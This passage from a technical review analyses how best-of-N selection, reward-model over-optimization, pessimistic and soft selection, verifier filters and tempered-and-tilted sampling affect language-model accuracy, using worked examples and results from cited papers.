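Until someone makes these measurements, blaming either component alone could mislead a developer. Blaming the temperature would suggest that the model's answers had become less useful, although a vote among them was about as accurate as before up to a temperature of 0.9. A developer who blamed the reward model would naturally replace it, even though it did better at lower temperatures, and the new one might lose accuracy in the same way if the pool simply contained more wrong answers. Lowering the temperature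 and changing the selector might each recover the same points, so the success of one remedy would not show how much of the loss came from each cause. The section on experiments that correctly attribute an alignment tax covers this problem.

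## Larger pools and imperfect reward models

A larger pool can lower accuracy even when the generation settings stay fixed. The whole loss then comes from selection, because the single-draw score does not depend on the pool size N. A larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer with an undeservedly high proxy reward, which best-of-N then returns. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Researchers call this decline in accuracy reward over-optimization or reward hacking.

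### How more candidates can lower accuracy

Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a prompt are correct and the reward model scores them 0.8. Another 59% are wrong and score 0.2. The remaining 1% are also wrong, but some feature of them raises their score to 1. If we pick a correct answer and a wrong answer at random, this reward model scores the correct one higher 98% of the time.

Best-of-N is right when the pool contains at least one correct answer and no overrated one, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.59^N.

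| N | Random pick | Best-of-N | Selection cost, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 8 | 40% | 90.8% | −50.8 |
| 64 | 40% | 52.6% | −12.6 |
| 256 | 40% | 7.6% | +32.4 |

Accuracy peaks at N = 8 candidates. From N = 92 onwards, picking a candidate at random would be more accurate than using the reward model. A perfect checker would almost always pick a correct answer at these larger sizes, so the drop in accuracy comes from selection.

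### How far best-of-N moves from the base model

The standard measure of how strongly best-of-N selects is its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, which is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

To derive this, let u be the share of the base model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, it has density N u^(N−1), which Khalaf and colleagues also use. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old densities, taken over the returned answers:

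∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) log(N u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, this is 0.64 for N = 4, 3.17 for N = 64 and 8.01 for N = 8,192. If the scores are continuous, ties never occur and the formula is exact. Otherwise it is an upper bound. For example, a model that always writes the same answer has a divergence of zero at every N.

The formula does not measure answer quality because it has no term for the reward model's accuracy. Ranking answers by an arbitrary fixed code would give the same figure as ranking them by a good reward model. The formula also excludes the generation cost, because the "base model" here is the model at the settings used to sample the pool. If a developer raises the temperature and then applies best-of-16, the formula covers only the effect of best-of-16.

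The divergence is also an average, and it grows slowly with N, while best-of-N can make an individual answer up to N times as likely. In the example, the overrated answers make up 1% of draws but 92% of returned answers at N = 256, although the divergence is at most 4.5.

### When the loss outgrows the gain

Huang and colleagues analysed how large N can become before selection does more harm than good. They compare the steered system with a better model, the comparator π\*, and bound the regret, which is how far the system's expected true reward falls short of the comparator's. The bound depends on two quantities. One is the reward model's mean squared error ε², averaged over the base model's answers. The other is the coverage coefficient,

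C = E_{y∼π\*} [ π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ]

where π_ref is the base model. A high C means poor coverage, because the comparator relies on answers that the base model rarely writes. For a comparator that writes only the base model's correct answers, in the same proportions, C is 1/p. With a single-draw accuracy of 0.2, C would be 5.

Once N is large enough relative to C, the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

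R_max · C · log(R_max/ε) / N + √(N ε²)

where R_max is the highest possible reward. The first term falls as N grows, because the pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparator's. The second term rises. Since best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely, the mean squared error over the *returned* answers can be up to N times ε².

Ignoring logarithmic factors and the reward scale, the best N grows as (C/ε)^(2/3) and gives a regret of about (Cε²)^(1/3). Huang and colleagues also prove that for every method that works from sampled answers, their probabilities and their proxy rewards, there is a problem on which the regret is at least √(Cε²)/4. Best-of-N cannot always reach this lower bound, even with the best N. Making ε a thousand times smaller reduces the lower bound a thousandfold but the best-of-N bound only a hundredfold.

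These are worst-case results, and best-of-N does better under a stricter coverage condition. If the ratio π\*(y)/π_ref(y) has a moderate upper limit for *every* answer, not just a moderate average, best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate. Tasks with right and wrong answers can meet this condition. For the comparator that produces only correct answers, the ratio is 1/p for each one, so the maximum equals the average.

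### The pessimistic alternative

In best-of-N, one number sets both the amount of compute and the strength of selection. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which aims to return each answer with probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max{ (r̂(y) − λ)/β, 0 }

Here r̂ is the proxy reward, β sets how cautious the method is, and λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers scoring below λ are never selected. Above λ, an answer's weight rises linearly with its score, so a rare answer with an extreme score gets a limited boost however many candidates the system draws.

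With β = 0.1 in the running example, λ is about 0.56. The method multiplies the probability of an overrated answer by 4.4 and that of a correct answer by 2.4. It returns a correct answer 96% of the time, while best-of-N peaks at 90.8%. In practice, the system estimates λ from N sampled answers. It then goes through candidates one at a time, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. In this example it always accepts an overrated answer, accepts a correct one 54% of the time and never accepts an ordinary wrong one, so it needs about four draws on average.

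The method still needs tuning. At β = 0.001, only the overrated answers score above λ, and accuracy falls to zero. At β = 1, selection is so weak that accuracy is 54%. With the right β, the guarantee matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor. For any fixed β, the guarantee still holds as N grows, although accuracy that starts above the guaranteed level can decline.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with four reward models. They sampled about 20,000 answers per question at temperature 1 and repeatedly drew subsets of 8,192 from them. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw for the smallest and largest reward models.

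| Base model and test | Best-of-N, smallest | Pessimism, smallest | Best-of-N, largest | Pessimism, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small, GSM8K | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Llama-3-3B, GSM8K | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | −20.1 | +10.3 | +102.1 | +91.4 |

The baseline is a single draw at the same settings, so a negative number reflects a selection cost, with no contribution from generation. With Mistral-7B on MATH, best-of-N cut single-draw accuracy by a fifth with one reward model and doubled it with the other, under the same sampling settings.

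Pessimism helped with the weak reward model but mostly reduced the gain with the strong one. On one GSM8K question that Huang and colleagues examined, the largest reward model gave its highest scores to correct answers, so picking the highest-scoring answer from a large enough pool would always give a correct one. In such a case, pessimism can only reduce accuracy.

The comparison favours pessimism because Huang and colleagues tuned β but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. When they also tuned N, the two methods performed about equally well. They attribute this to the tests, where answers are either right or wrong, so the stricter coverage condition holds.

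### Win rate instead of expected reward

A later analysis, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), reaches a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N by measuring success and error differently. It replaces expected reward with win rate, the chance that the returned answer beats a fresh draw from the base model, counting a tie as half a win. Sriraman and Block argue that developers usually train reward models on comparisons between answers, so the true reward may have no meaningful numerical scale.

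For the same reason, they replace squared error with pairwise error, ε_pw, which is how often the reward model and the true ranking disagree about which of two random answers is better. Doubling every proxy reward changes the squared error but not the pairwise error or the answers that best-of-N picks.

Their third change concerns coverage. For a number M, they measure how much of the comparator's probability exceeds M times the base model's, and call this E_M. The regret in win rate is then at most a constant times

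N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N / log(1/ε_pw)

They also prove that no method can guarantee better than the smallest possible value of M · ε_pw + E_M, up to a constant. The two expressions differ only by a logarithmic factor, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal for win rate.

This is consistent with the earlier result, because the problems on which Huang and colleagues show best-of-N doing badly involve rare answers with large differences in reward, which hardly affect a win rate. A slightly worse answer and a disastrous one each count as one loss. Expected reward may therefore be the better measure for a developer worried about rare but severe failures. Sriraman and Block show that a low pairwise error does not guarantee a low regret in expected reward. When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, and both analyses support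 best-of-N with a tuned N.

Over-optimization remains possible under the new assumptions because the first term still grows with N. As a remedy, Sriraman and Block propose returning a random answer from the top N/M candidates instead of the single best. With M = 4 and N = 256 in the running example, the system picks at random from the top 64. Overrated answers make up about 4% of the top quarter, so accuracy is about 96% and stays there as N grows. With M = 100, the top group consists almost entirely of overrated answers and the method fails, so choosing M takes as much care as choosing N did before.

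This method can outperform InferenceTimePessimism by an arbitrarily large factor when measured by win rate. But the evidence is entirely theoretical, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the dominant method wherever accuracy doesn't need to keep improving as N grows.

### Tuning N with labelled answers

All of these methods have a setting whose best value depends on how the reward model errs. HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, estimates it from a sample of answers that have both a proxy reward and a true one, which could come from a stronger but more expensive judge. It converts each proxy reward to its percentile u and estimates the average true reward r(u) at each percentile. For best-of-N, it then finds the N at which a small increase no longer changes the expected true reward:

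∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0

In the running example, r(u) is 0 up to the 59th percentile, 1 from there to the 99th, and 0 above that. The equation gives N = 7.65, which rounds to 8, the N at which the first table peaks. The same labelled sample can also be used to tune the selection strength λ in soft best-of-N with N fixed. Calibration happens once and needs no further access to the language model, although changing the generation settings could make the labels outdated.

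Khalaf and colleagues base the method on a theorem that the expected true reward either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. They state it for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold that generally. For example, if answers are correct only when their reward-model scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, best-of-N accuracy rises to 61% at N = 3, falls to about 5% near N = 45 and climbs back to 63% at N = 1,000. The theorem holds if r(u) itself changes direction at most once. Plotting the whole curve is safer because the equation can have several solutions, one of which may be a minimum.

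One synthetic test used 60,000 answers to a single summarisation prompt and a proxy reward made misleading only for its top-scoring answers. Even when only the top 5% were affected, soft best-of-N with a tuned strength achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached roughly 50.

They also trained small reward models on preferences generated by a larger one, whose scores served as the true reward, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell, and tuning recovered the peak. In others, the small model conflicted with the larger one from the start, and picking an answer at random worked best.

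### A general reward model on capability tests

Developers usually steer with reward models trained on general preferences, not graded mathematics. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) tested one such model on five capability benchmarks, including IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and MMLU-Redux, which tests knowledge. The language model was Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, and the reward model came from the same family. Each method used 1,024 samples per question at temperature 1.

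| Method | Average | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.5 | 74.3 | 31.6 | 57.1 | 45.3 | 59.3 |
| Voting | 62.3 | 86.3 | 49.4 | 59.4 | 43.7 | 72.6 |
| Reward-weighted voting | 59.2 | 85.2 | 53.0 | 62.2 | 46.1 | 49.5 |
| QAlign | 67.1 | 87.8 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 51.5 | 75.4 |

The first three methods sample independently from the same model at the same settings, so the differences between them come from selection. Best-of-N scored 8.8 points below voting on average and beat it only on TruthfulQA. On IFEval, where answers have no single final value to vote on, the two voting methods use minimum Bayes risk decoding with word overlap as the utility.

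Faria and Smith report that QAlign, their own method, improves average accuracy by 57% relative to a single answer, which implies a single-answer average near 43%. Best-of-N therefore still gained about 11 points over a random pick, even though its accuracy had peaked at a smaller budget. Over-optimization reduced the benefit of selection but did not make the selection cost positive. A developer who compared only N = 1 with N = 1,024 would see an improvement and miss the decline after the peak.

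QAlign replaces independent sampling with a chain of revisions. At each step, it picks a random position in the current answer and has the model rewrite everything after it. It accepts the new version with probability

min{ 1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) · L_old/L_new }

where r is the reward and L the length. With β = 0.5, the value used in these tests, a revision of the same length that lowers the reward by 0.5 has a 37% chance of acceptance. After many steps, the answers follow a fixed distribution in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(r/β). QAlign then takes a vote among them. More computation brings the chain closer to this distribution, whereas a larger N in best-of-N keeps pushing towards more extreme rewards.

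QAlign's advantage over best-of-N can't be credited to generation or selection alone, because QAlign uses the reward while producing candidates and then votes among them instead of picking the one with the highest reward. It also averaged 67.1, compared with 65.6 for voting among answers from the preference-trained version of Tülu 3. QAlign led on MATH-500 and TruthfulQA, while the preference-trained model was slightly ahead on the other three tests.

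A specialised reward model delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Faria and Smith used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained a reward model on graded answers to mathematics problems. On GSM8K, best-of-N outperformed QAlign for a while as the budget grew, but then its error rate began to rise. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in such problems and adds irrelevant clauses, best-of-N and reward-weighted voting degraded more than plain voting.

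### Checkers that accept or reject

Some selectors, such as test suites, accept or reject candidates without scoring them. If the system returns a random accepted candidate, accuracy on a prompt levels off as N grows and never falls, because a larger pool does not make the accepted answers less reliable.

The limit follows from three numbers. Let p be the single-draw accuracy, τ the true-positive rate (the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer) and f the false-positive rate (the chance that it accepts a wrong one). One draw is both correct and accepted with probability τp, and it is accepted at all with probability

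s = τp + f(1 − p)

The precision, or share of accepted answers that are correct, is therefore τp/s. The chance that the checker accepts at least one of N independent candidates is 1 − (1 − s)^N. Multiplying the two gives the chance of success:

S_N = [1 − (1 − s)^N] · τp/s

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and a more general version for several language models. As N grows, the first factor approaches 1 and accuracy approaches the precision.

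Suppose a checker has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. If p is 0.2, the precision is 0.18/0.26, or 69%. If different generation settings lower p to 0.1, the precision falls to 0.09/0.18, or 50%.

| N | Accuracy when p = 0.2 | Accuracy when p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| 16 | 68.7% | 47.9% |
| 64 | 69.2% | 50.0% |

Worse sampling thus lowers the accuracy an unchanged checker can reach, however many samples are drawn. The checker multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by τ/f, which is 9 here. That turns odds of 1 to 4 into 9 to 4, but odds of 1 to 9 only into 1 to 1. With a perfect checker, the difference would barely show at N = 64, because coverage is above 99% in both columns.

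At N = 64, final accuracy falls by 19.2 points. The drop in the single-draw score accounts for 10 of those points. The other 9.2 are interaction, because the same checker adds 49.2 points to the better candidates and only 40 to the worse ones. Someone who looked only at the accepted answers might conclude that the checker had got worse, although neither of its error rates changed.

With N = 1, the filter reduces accuracy from 20% to 18%, because it sometimes rejects a correct answer and the system has no other to return. Iyengar found a larger drop in software repair on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per issue, accepting only patches that a language model rated above 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar's planning method, which uses a small labelled sample to choose settings, chose no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four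 or more. But with two or more attempts, returning the highest-rated patch outperformed every threshold.

The formula also helps explain why accuracy can decline under best-of-N but not under a filter. Iyengar proves that best-of-N accuracy approaches the precision among the top-scoring answers, while a filter's accuracy approaches the average precision of all the answers it accepts. In the running example, the top-scoring answers are all wrong, so best-of-N accuracy falls to zero. The accuracy of a filter that accepted every answer scoring at least 0.8 would approach 40/41, or 98%.

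The error rates depend on what the language model writes. Iyengar recounts that Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed in 2024 that false positives in unit tests limit the accuracy of repeated sampling. They also found that models with higher single-draw accuracy tended to have higher false-positive rates. Iyengar confirmed this pattern for 17 models on HumanEval, using a more thorough set of tests to determine which programs were correct. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

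Part of this effect may be avoidable when the checker gives a score. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong MATH-500 answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion one. After Iyengar adjusted the thresholds so that each reward model accepted 90% of the correct answers from each Llama model, the number fell to 9, about what chance would produce.

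Using more judge calls does not reliably raise the limit either. A majority vote among k calls lowers precision when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine multiplied acceptance by 1.05 for wrong answers and 1.03 for correct ones, and final accuracy hardly changed. The judges often made the same mistakes, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by 4.8 points at N = 64.

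## Temperature moved into the selection score

The methods so far apply temperature during sampling and use the reward to select among candidates. A selector can also produce the effect of temperature by using the probability that the generating model assigns to each candidate. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) includes this probability in the selection score, with separate parameters for the model's sharpness and the reward's strength.

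### The target distribution

Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes the whole answer y at temperature 1, and let r(y) be the proxy reward. Wang and colleagues look for the distribution π that maximises

E_π[ β r(y) + (α − 1) log p(y) ] − KL(π ‖ p)

The KL divergence is the average of log π(y) − log p(y), so the expression equals

E_π[ β r(y) + α log p(y) − log π(y) ]

Let C be the sum of p(y)^α exp(β r(y)) over all answers. The expression is then log C minus the KL divergence between π and

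π\*(y) = p(y)^α exp(β r(y)) / C

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π\* is the solution. Wang and colleagues call it the tempered and tilted distribution, because α acts as an inverse temperature on the model and β tilts the result towards the reward.

| Value | Effect of α, with β fixed | Effect of β, with α fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Favours answers the model finds unlikely | Favours answers with low rewards |
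| 0 | Ignores the model's probabilities | Ignores the reward |
| 1 | Keeps the model's probabilities as they are | Multiplies the odds between two answers by 2.7 for each point of difference in reward |
| Very large | Leaves only the most likely answer | Leaves only the answer with the highest reward |

Setting α to 0 makes sense only for a short list of possible answers. In free text it would give every string of tokens the same starting weight, and most strings are gibberish.

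### Soft best-of-N with a second term

No one can compute C for long answers, so a practical system approximates π\* by sampling. For α = 1, soft best-of-N from the first section does this by drawing candidates from p and giving each a selection weight of exp(β r). An answer's chance of being returned is then roughly proportional to its chance of being drawn times its selection weight, or p(y) exp(β r(y)).

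*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between the target and this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/N and, for rewards between 0 and 1, is at most sinh²(β/2)/N. With β = 2 and 16 candidates, the bound is 0.09. With β = 10, the bound is too loose to be useful until N reaches the thousands, because a strong tilt can put most of the target's probability on answers that a small pool rarely contains.

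Wang and colleagues extend the method to other values of α. Sampling already supplies one factor of p(y), so the selector has to supply the remaining α − 1. It therefore picks a candidate with probability proportional to the exponential of

(α − 1) log p(y) + β r(y)

The candidates still come from the model at temperature 1. A system can also use hard selection, which returns the candidate with the highest score.

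Suppose a pool contains candidates A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5. The model was eight times as likely to write A as C, and four times as likely to write B as C.

| α | β | Chance of picking A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 12.2% | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 0 | 61.5% | 30.8% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 34.3% | 46.6% | 19.2% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.3% | 34.7% | 64.1% |
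| 0 | 1 | 2.4% | 12.9% | 84.8% |

If B is correct and C is a rare answer with an undeserved reward, no value of β makes B the most likely selection while α is 1. A positive β favours C and a negative one favours A. With α = 2 and β = 1, B is the most likely selection because it scores fairly well on both terms. But if C is correct, raising α from 1 to 2 at β = 1 reduces the chance of returning it from 54.7% to 19.2%.

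### One loss, two possible attributions

A developer can apply the exponent α by changing how the model samples candidates, or afterwards in the selection score. The identity from the first section gives different results for the two methods, even though the final behaviour is the same.

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with three options, giving the correct letter a probability of 70% and the wrong ones 20% and 10%. With α = 0.5 and no reward, the target is proportional to the square roots of these probabilities, so the correct letter gets 52.3%. For a one-letter answer, sampling at temperature 2 produces exactly this distribution. So does sampling at temperature 1 and selecting with the score −0.5 log p, if the pool is large.

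| | Reference | Single draw from the pool | Returned answer | Generation cost, points | Selection cost, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent in the sampler | 70% | 52.3% | 52.3% | 17.7 | 0 |
| Exponent in the selector | 70% | 70% | 52.3% | 0 | 17.7 |

Both rows describe their systems correctly, so a claim that "temperature" or "the selector" caused the loss means little without the sampling settings and every term of the selection score.

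Mixing the two implementations can also apply the exponent twice. If a developer raises the sampling temperature to 2 but leaves −0.5 log p in the score, the model's preferences cancel out and the system picks each letter a third of the time. In general, the score should be α log p + β r − log q, where q is the candidate's probability under the settings that produced it. No score can recover an answer that a truncation rule has given zero probability, so truncation cannot be moved to the selector.

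### Whole answers and single tokens

For answers longer than one token, setting α = 2 and setting the temperature to 0.5 are different operations. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves this with an example of two-token answers. The probabilities in the example add up to 0.9, so the table below shows them rescaled and rounded.

| Answer | Original probability | Temperature 0.5 at each token | Whole answer, α = 2 |
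|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 44% | 38.2% | 55.3% |
| ba | 28% | 30.9% | 22.4% |
| bb | 28% | 30.9% | 22.4% |

The most likely answer is ab, but the most likely first token is b, which has a 56% probability. Lowering the temperature makes b even more likely as the first token, so ab becomes less likely. Whole-answer sharpening makes ab more likely because it compares finished answers.

*Power-SMC* (2026) traces the difference to normalisation. Temperature rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 at every token, whereas whole-answer sharpening rescales only once, over complete answers. According to *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), whole-answer sharpening favours tokens after which the model is more certain how to continue. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) constructs two-token distributions on which the two methods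 produce almost entirely different answers.

The term (α − 1) log p in a selection score therefore does not have the same effect as changing the ordinary temperature setting. Its counterpart in generation is a special sampler such as Karan and Du's, which works like QAlign but accepts or rejects each revision using p^α instead of a reward.

### When sharpening loses the vote

In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) compared voting over eight ordinary samples with voting after whole-answer sharpening at α = 4, across three models and three benchmarks. Sharpening lowered accuracy in seven of the nine combinations, by up to 18.5 points, even though it can raise the total probability of correct answers.

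A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose three solutions lead to the correct answer, each with probability 15%, and one solution with probability 20% leads to a wrong answer. The remaining 35% is spread thinly over many other wrong answers. A vote over a large pool picks the correct answer, which has 45% of the probability. Raising every probability to the fourth power nearly eliminates the thinly spread answers. The correct answer's share rises to 48.7%, but the share of the wrong answer that had 20% rises to 51.3%, so that answer wins the vote.

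Yang and colleagues also prove that drawing from the sharpened distribution and weighting ordinary samples by p^(α−1) lead to the same winner, given enough samples and a clear margin. In the example, accuracy on this prompt falls from 45% for a single ordinary draw to zero for the vote under either method. The sharpened sampler raises single-draw accuracy to 48.7%, so its generation cost is −3.7 points and its selection cost is 48.7 points. An experimenter who looked only at single draws would call it an improvement. With weighted votes, the generation cost is zero and the selection cost is 45 points.

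They identify another problem with any method that uses a fixed α. For α close to 1, the distance between the sharpened and original distributions is about (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of log p across answers. The same exponent can therefore barely change the distribution for one prompt and reduce it to a single answer for another. To fix this, they replace log p with a candidate's rank among the answers to the same prompt and limit the extra weight of the top ranks.

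### A reward of known accuracy

Wang and colleagues first tested their method on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures and two to five answer options. The main model was LLaVA-1.5-7B, which reads images and text. They limited its output to one letter so they could compute π\* exactly without drawing a pool. The reward was synthetic and favoured the correct option at a rate they controlled. They tuned α and β on 200 questions with known answers and tested them on the other 4,041.

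Without the reward, ordinary sampling scored 63.4% and always taking the most likely letter scored 66.1%. Following the reward alone gave the accuracy built into it. Tuned combinations of the model and the reward generally did better than either alone. The best α was near zero when the reward was very accurate, since the model could improve little on it, and larger when the reward was moderately accurate.

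When the reward's accuracy was below about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing on this test, the best β was negative. On a two-option question, a reward that is right 30% of the time favors the wrong answer 70% of the time, so the system does better by choosing the answer with the lower reward. A developer needs labelled answers to detect and exploit this reversal, and real reward models may not err as uniformly as a synthetic one.

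The ablation with α = 1 and β ≥ 0 is essentially HedgeTune. When the reward's accuracy was 40% or less, tuning set β to 0, leaving only the model's ordinary sampling, which scored 63.4%. With α free, tuning could instead sharpen the model towards greedy decoding, which scored 66.1%.

That comparison overstates the benefit of a free α. The system sampled its answer from π\*, so fixing α at 1 also limited how reliably it could pick the most probable letter. If it had always returned that letter, only the ratio of β to α would have mattered for positive α, and a system with α = 1 could have matched any other positive α by adjusting β. With α = 1 and β = 0, it would have scored 66.1%. Much of the gain from a free α here probably comes from less random answers. In selection from a sampled pool, however, α = 1 removes log p from the score, and the ScienceQA ablation does not test the effect of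 removing it.

### Four models scoring one another

The second experiment used GSM8K and no reward model. One of four small language models wrote up to 200 solutions to each problem, and all four scored each solution by the probability they assigned to its text. A weighted sum of log-probabilities is called a logarithmic opinion pool, and its weights usually cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Wang and colleagues drop both conditions and call the result a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP. The tempered and tilted distribution is a SLOP with one language model and one reward model.

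They tuned the four weights on 200 problems and tested them on 1,119 others. The table shows average accuracy for pools of 20 to 200 candidates. The best-of-N column shows accuracy for the most successful of the simpler scores, which were each model's likelihood alone and the unweighted sum.

| Model writing the solutions | Single draw | Best-of-N | SLOP, random selection | SLOP, hard selection |
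|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

The sampling settings are the same within each row, so the gains over a single draw come from selection. With hard selection, the selection cost ranges from −21.9 points for Qwen2 to −2.8 for Phi-3.5, where a negative cost is a gain. Most of that gain does not depend on tuned weights, since SLOP beat the best simple score by only 1.4 to 3.4 points for the three weaker models and trailed it slightly for Phi-3.5. Single draws from Phi-3.5 also beat selection from every other model's pool, so a developer with these four models would do better to use Phi-3.5 alone.

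Phi-3.5 had the largest weight in all four pools, at 33.9 when Gemma wrote the solutions and 35.0 when Qwen2 did. Some weights were negative, including Qwen2's weight on its own solutions. Wang and colleagues divided each log-probability by the number of tokens to avoid favouring answers of a particular length, and the size of the weights depends on this change.

Two 300-token solutions that differ by 0.1 in average log-probability differ by 30 in total, so without the division by length, α = 2 would favour the more probable one by a factor of about 10 trillion. With the division, the system no longer targets p^α for a fixed α. For a 200-token solution, the tuned weights correspond to an α between 0.98 and 1.08 for the model that wrote it. Values such as 0.5 or 2, which are common for token temperature, would be far too strong for whole answers of this length.

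Wang and colleagues also analyse why it helps for the scoring models to make different mistakes. In a simplified model of two-option questions where each scorer is right 84% of the time, four scorers with unrelated errors would together be right 98% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, four scorers would be right 90% of the time, and adding more could not raise accuracy above 92%.

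One GSM8K ablation set all four weights to 1, which corresponds to α = 1 and removes the generator's own probability from the score. Average accuracy was 55.5% for Gemma's solutions, 56.0% for Qwen2's, 71.6% for Qwen3's and 84.3% for Phi-3.5's. Because this ablation also left the other three weights untuned, it doesn't isolate the value of the generator's own probability. Doing so would require fixing only the generator's weight at 1 and tuning the rest. Both experiments used 200 labelled problems, so they don't show how many the tuning needs. With pools of 200 solutions, tuning required grading up to 40,000 solutions, though a program can do this from 200 known answers. Accuracy was the goal in both experiments, and Wang and colleagues leave safety objectives to future work, so the results don't measure an alignment tax.

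### The tilted-temperature decoder

Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, arrive at the same form of distribution from coverage instead of reward. They ask which sampling distribution gives the highest pass@k for a prompt under two constraints. A minimum entropy stops the distribution from collapsing onto one answer, and a maximum cross-entropy keeps its answers plausible to the original model. When both constraints bind, the optimum over whole answers is proportional to

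( p(y) exp(η U(y)) )^(1/T)

where U(y) is 1 if the answer passes the checker and 0 if it fails. This is the tempered and tilted distribution with α = 1/T, β = η/T and the checker's verdict as the reward.

To sample from it token by token, the decoder replaces U with a value V for each possible next token. V depends on all the ways the answer could continue and whether each would pass. Computing V exactly would require knowing every one of those verdicts, so a real decoder can only approximate the optimum.

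The theorem also explains less about why larger pools favour higher temperatures than its framing suggests. For one prompt, the best distribution under fixed constraints is the same for every k, as was the best temperature in the section on perfect checkers. Papagiannis and colleagues obtain a dependence on k by adding a penalty for low diversity, which lets the minimum entropy vary with k. Even then, the best temperature rises with k only when pass@k is above about 63%, and it falls with k when pass@k is lower. The difference between easy and hard problems produces the effect without this penalty.

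Ordinary temperature becomes optimal, according to their analysis, when the model is calibrated. Calibration usually means that answers given a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Here it means that the verdict is a linear function of the answer's average log-probability per token:

U(y) = s · (log p(y))/n + c + error, with the error never larger than ε

where n is the number of tokens. If s is positive and ε is zero, more probable answers are always better, the checker adds no information, and the optimum is p^a, with the minimum entropy fixing the exponent a. This is still whole-answer sharpening. It equals token temperature only if the choice of the next token does not affect how concentrated the continuations are.

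The condition is very hard to meet when the checker only passes or fails answers. With ε = 0, all correct answers would need the same average log-probability, and all wrong answers would need to share a different one. With an error of ε, the theorem guarantees a single-draw success rate within 2ε of the optimum. But if a correct and a wrong answer have the same average log-probability, ε must be at least 0.5, and the guarantee allows a shortfall of 100 percentage points. The argument for using plain temperature on real programs therefore depends on experiments.

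Papagiannis and colleagues tested two decoders on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of programming problems, using three models and 64 test problems per benchmark. The first, calibrated temperature decoding, samples at a temperature that meets the minimum entropy, and it performed about as well as a tuned fixed temperature. The second, TMAD-Gated, trains a small network to predict whether a partial program will eventually pass and uses these predictions at uncertain or structurally important tokens. TMAD-Gated had the best coverage in 16 of 18 comparisons, and it raised pass@5 from 36.7% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on MBPP.

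Most of the other gains were smaller, and on HumanEval the standard deviations between runs reached 10 points. The baseline was also at a disadvantage at pass@10 and pass@15, because the researchers chose its temperature for pass@5 and kept it for the larger pools. The prediction network ranked a successful partial program above an unsuccessful one only about 64% of the time.

TMAD-Gated selects during generation, like the token-level steering in the first section, so its single-draw score is its score with the network's predictions switched off and the temperature at each token unchanged.

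## Safety steering with different sampling settings in each arm

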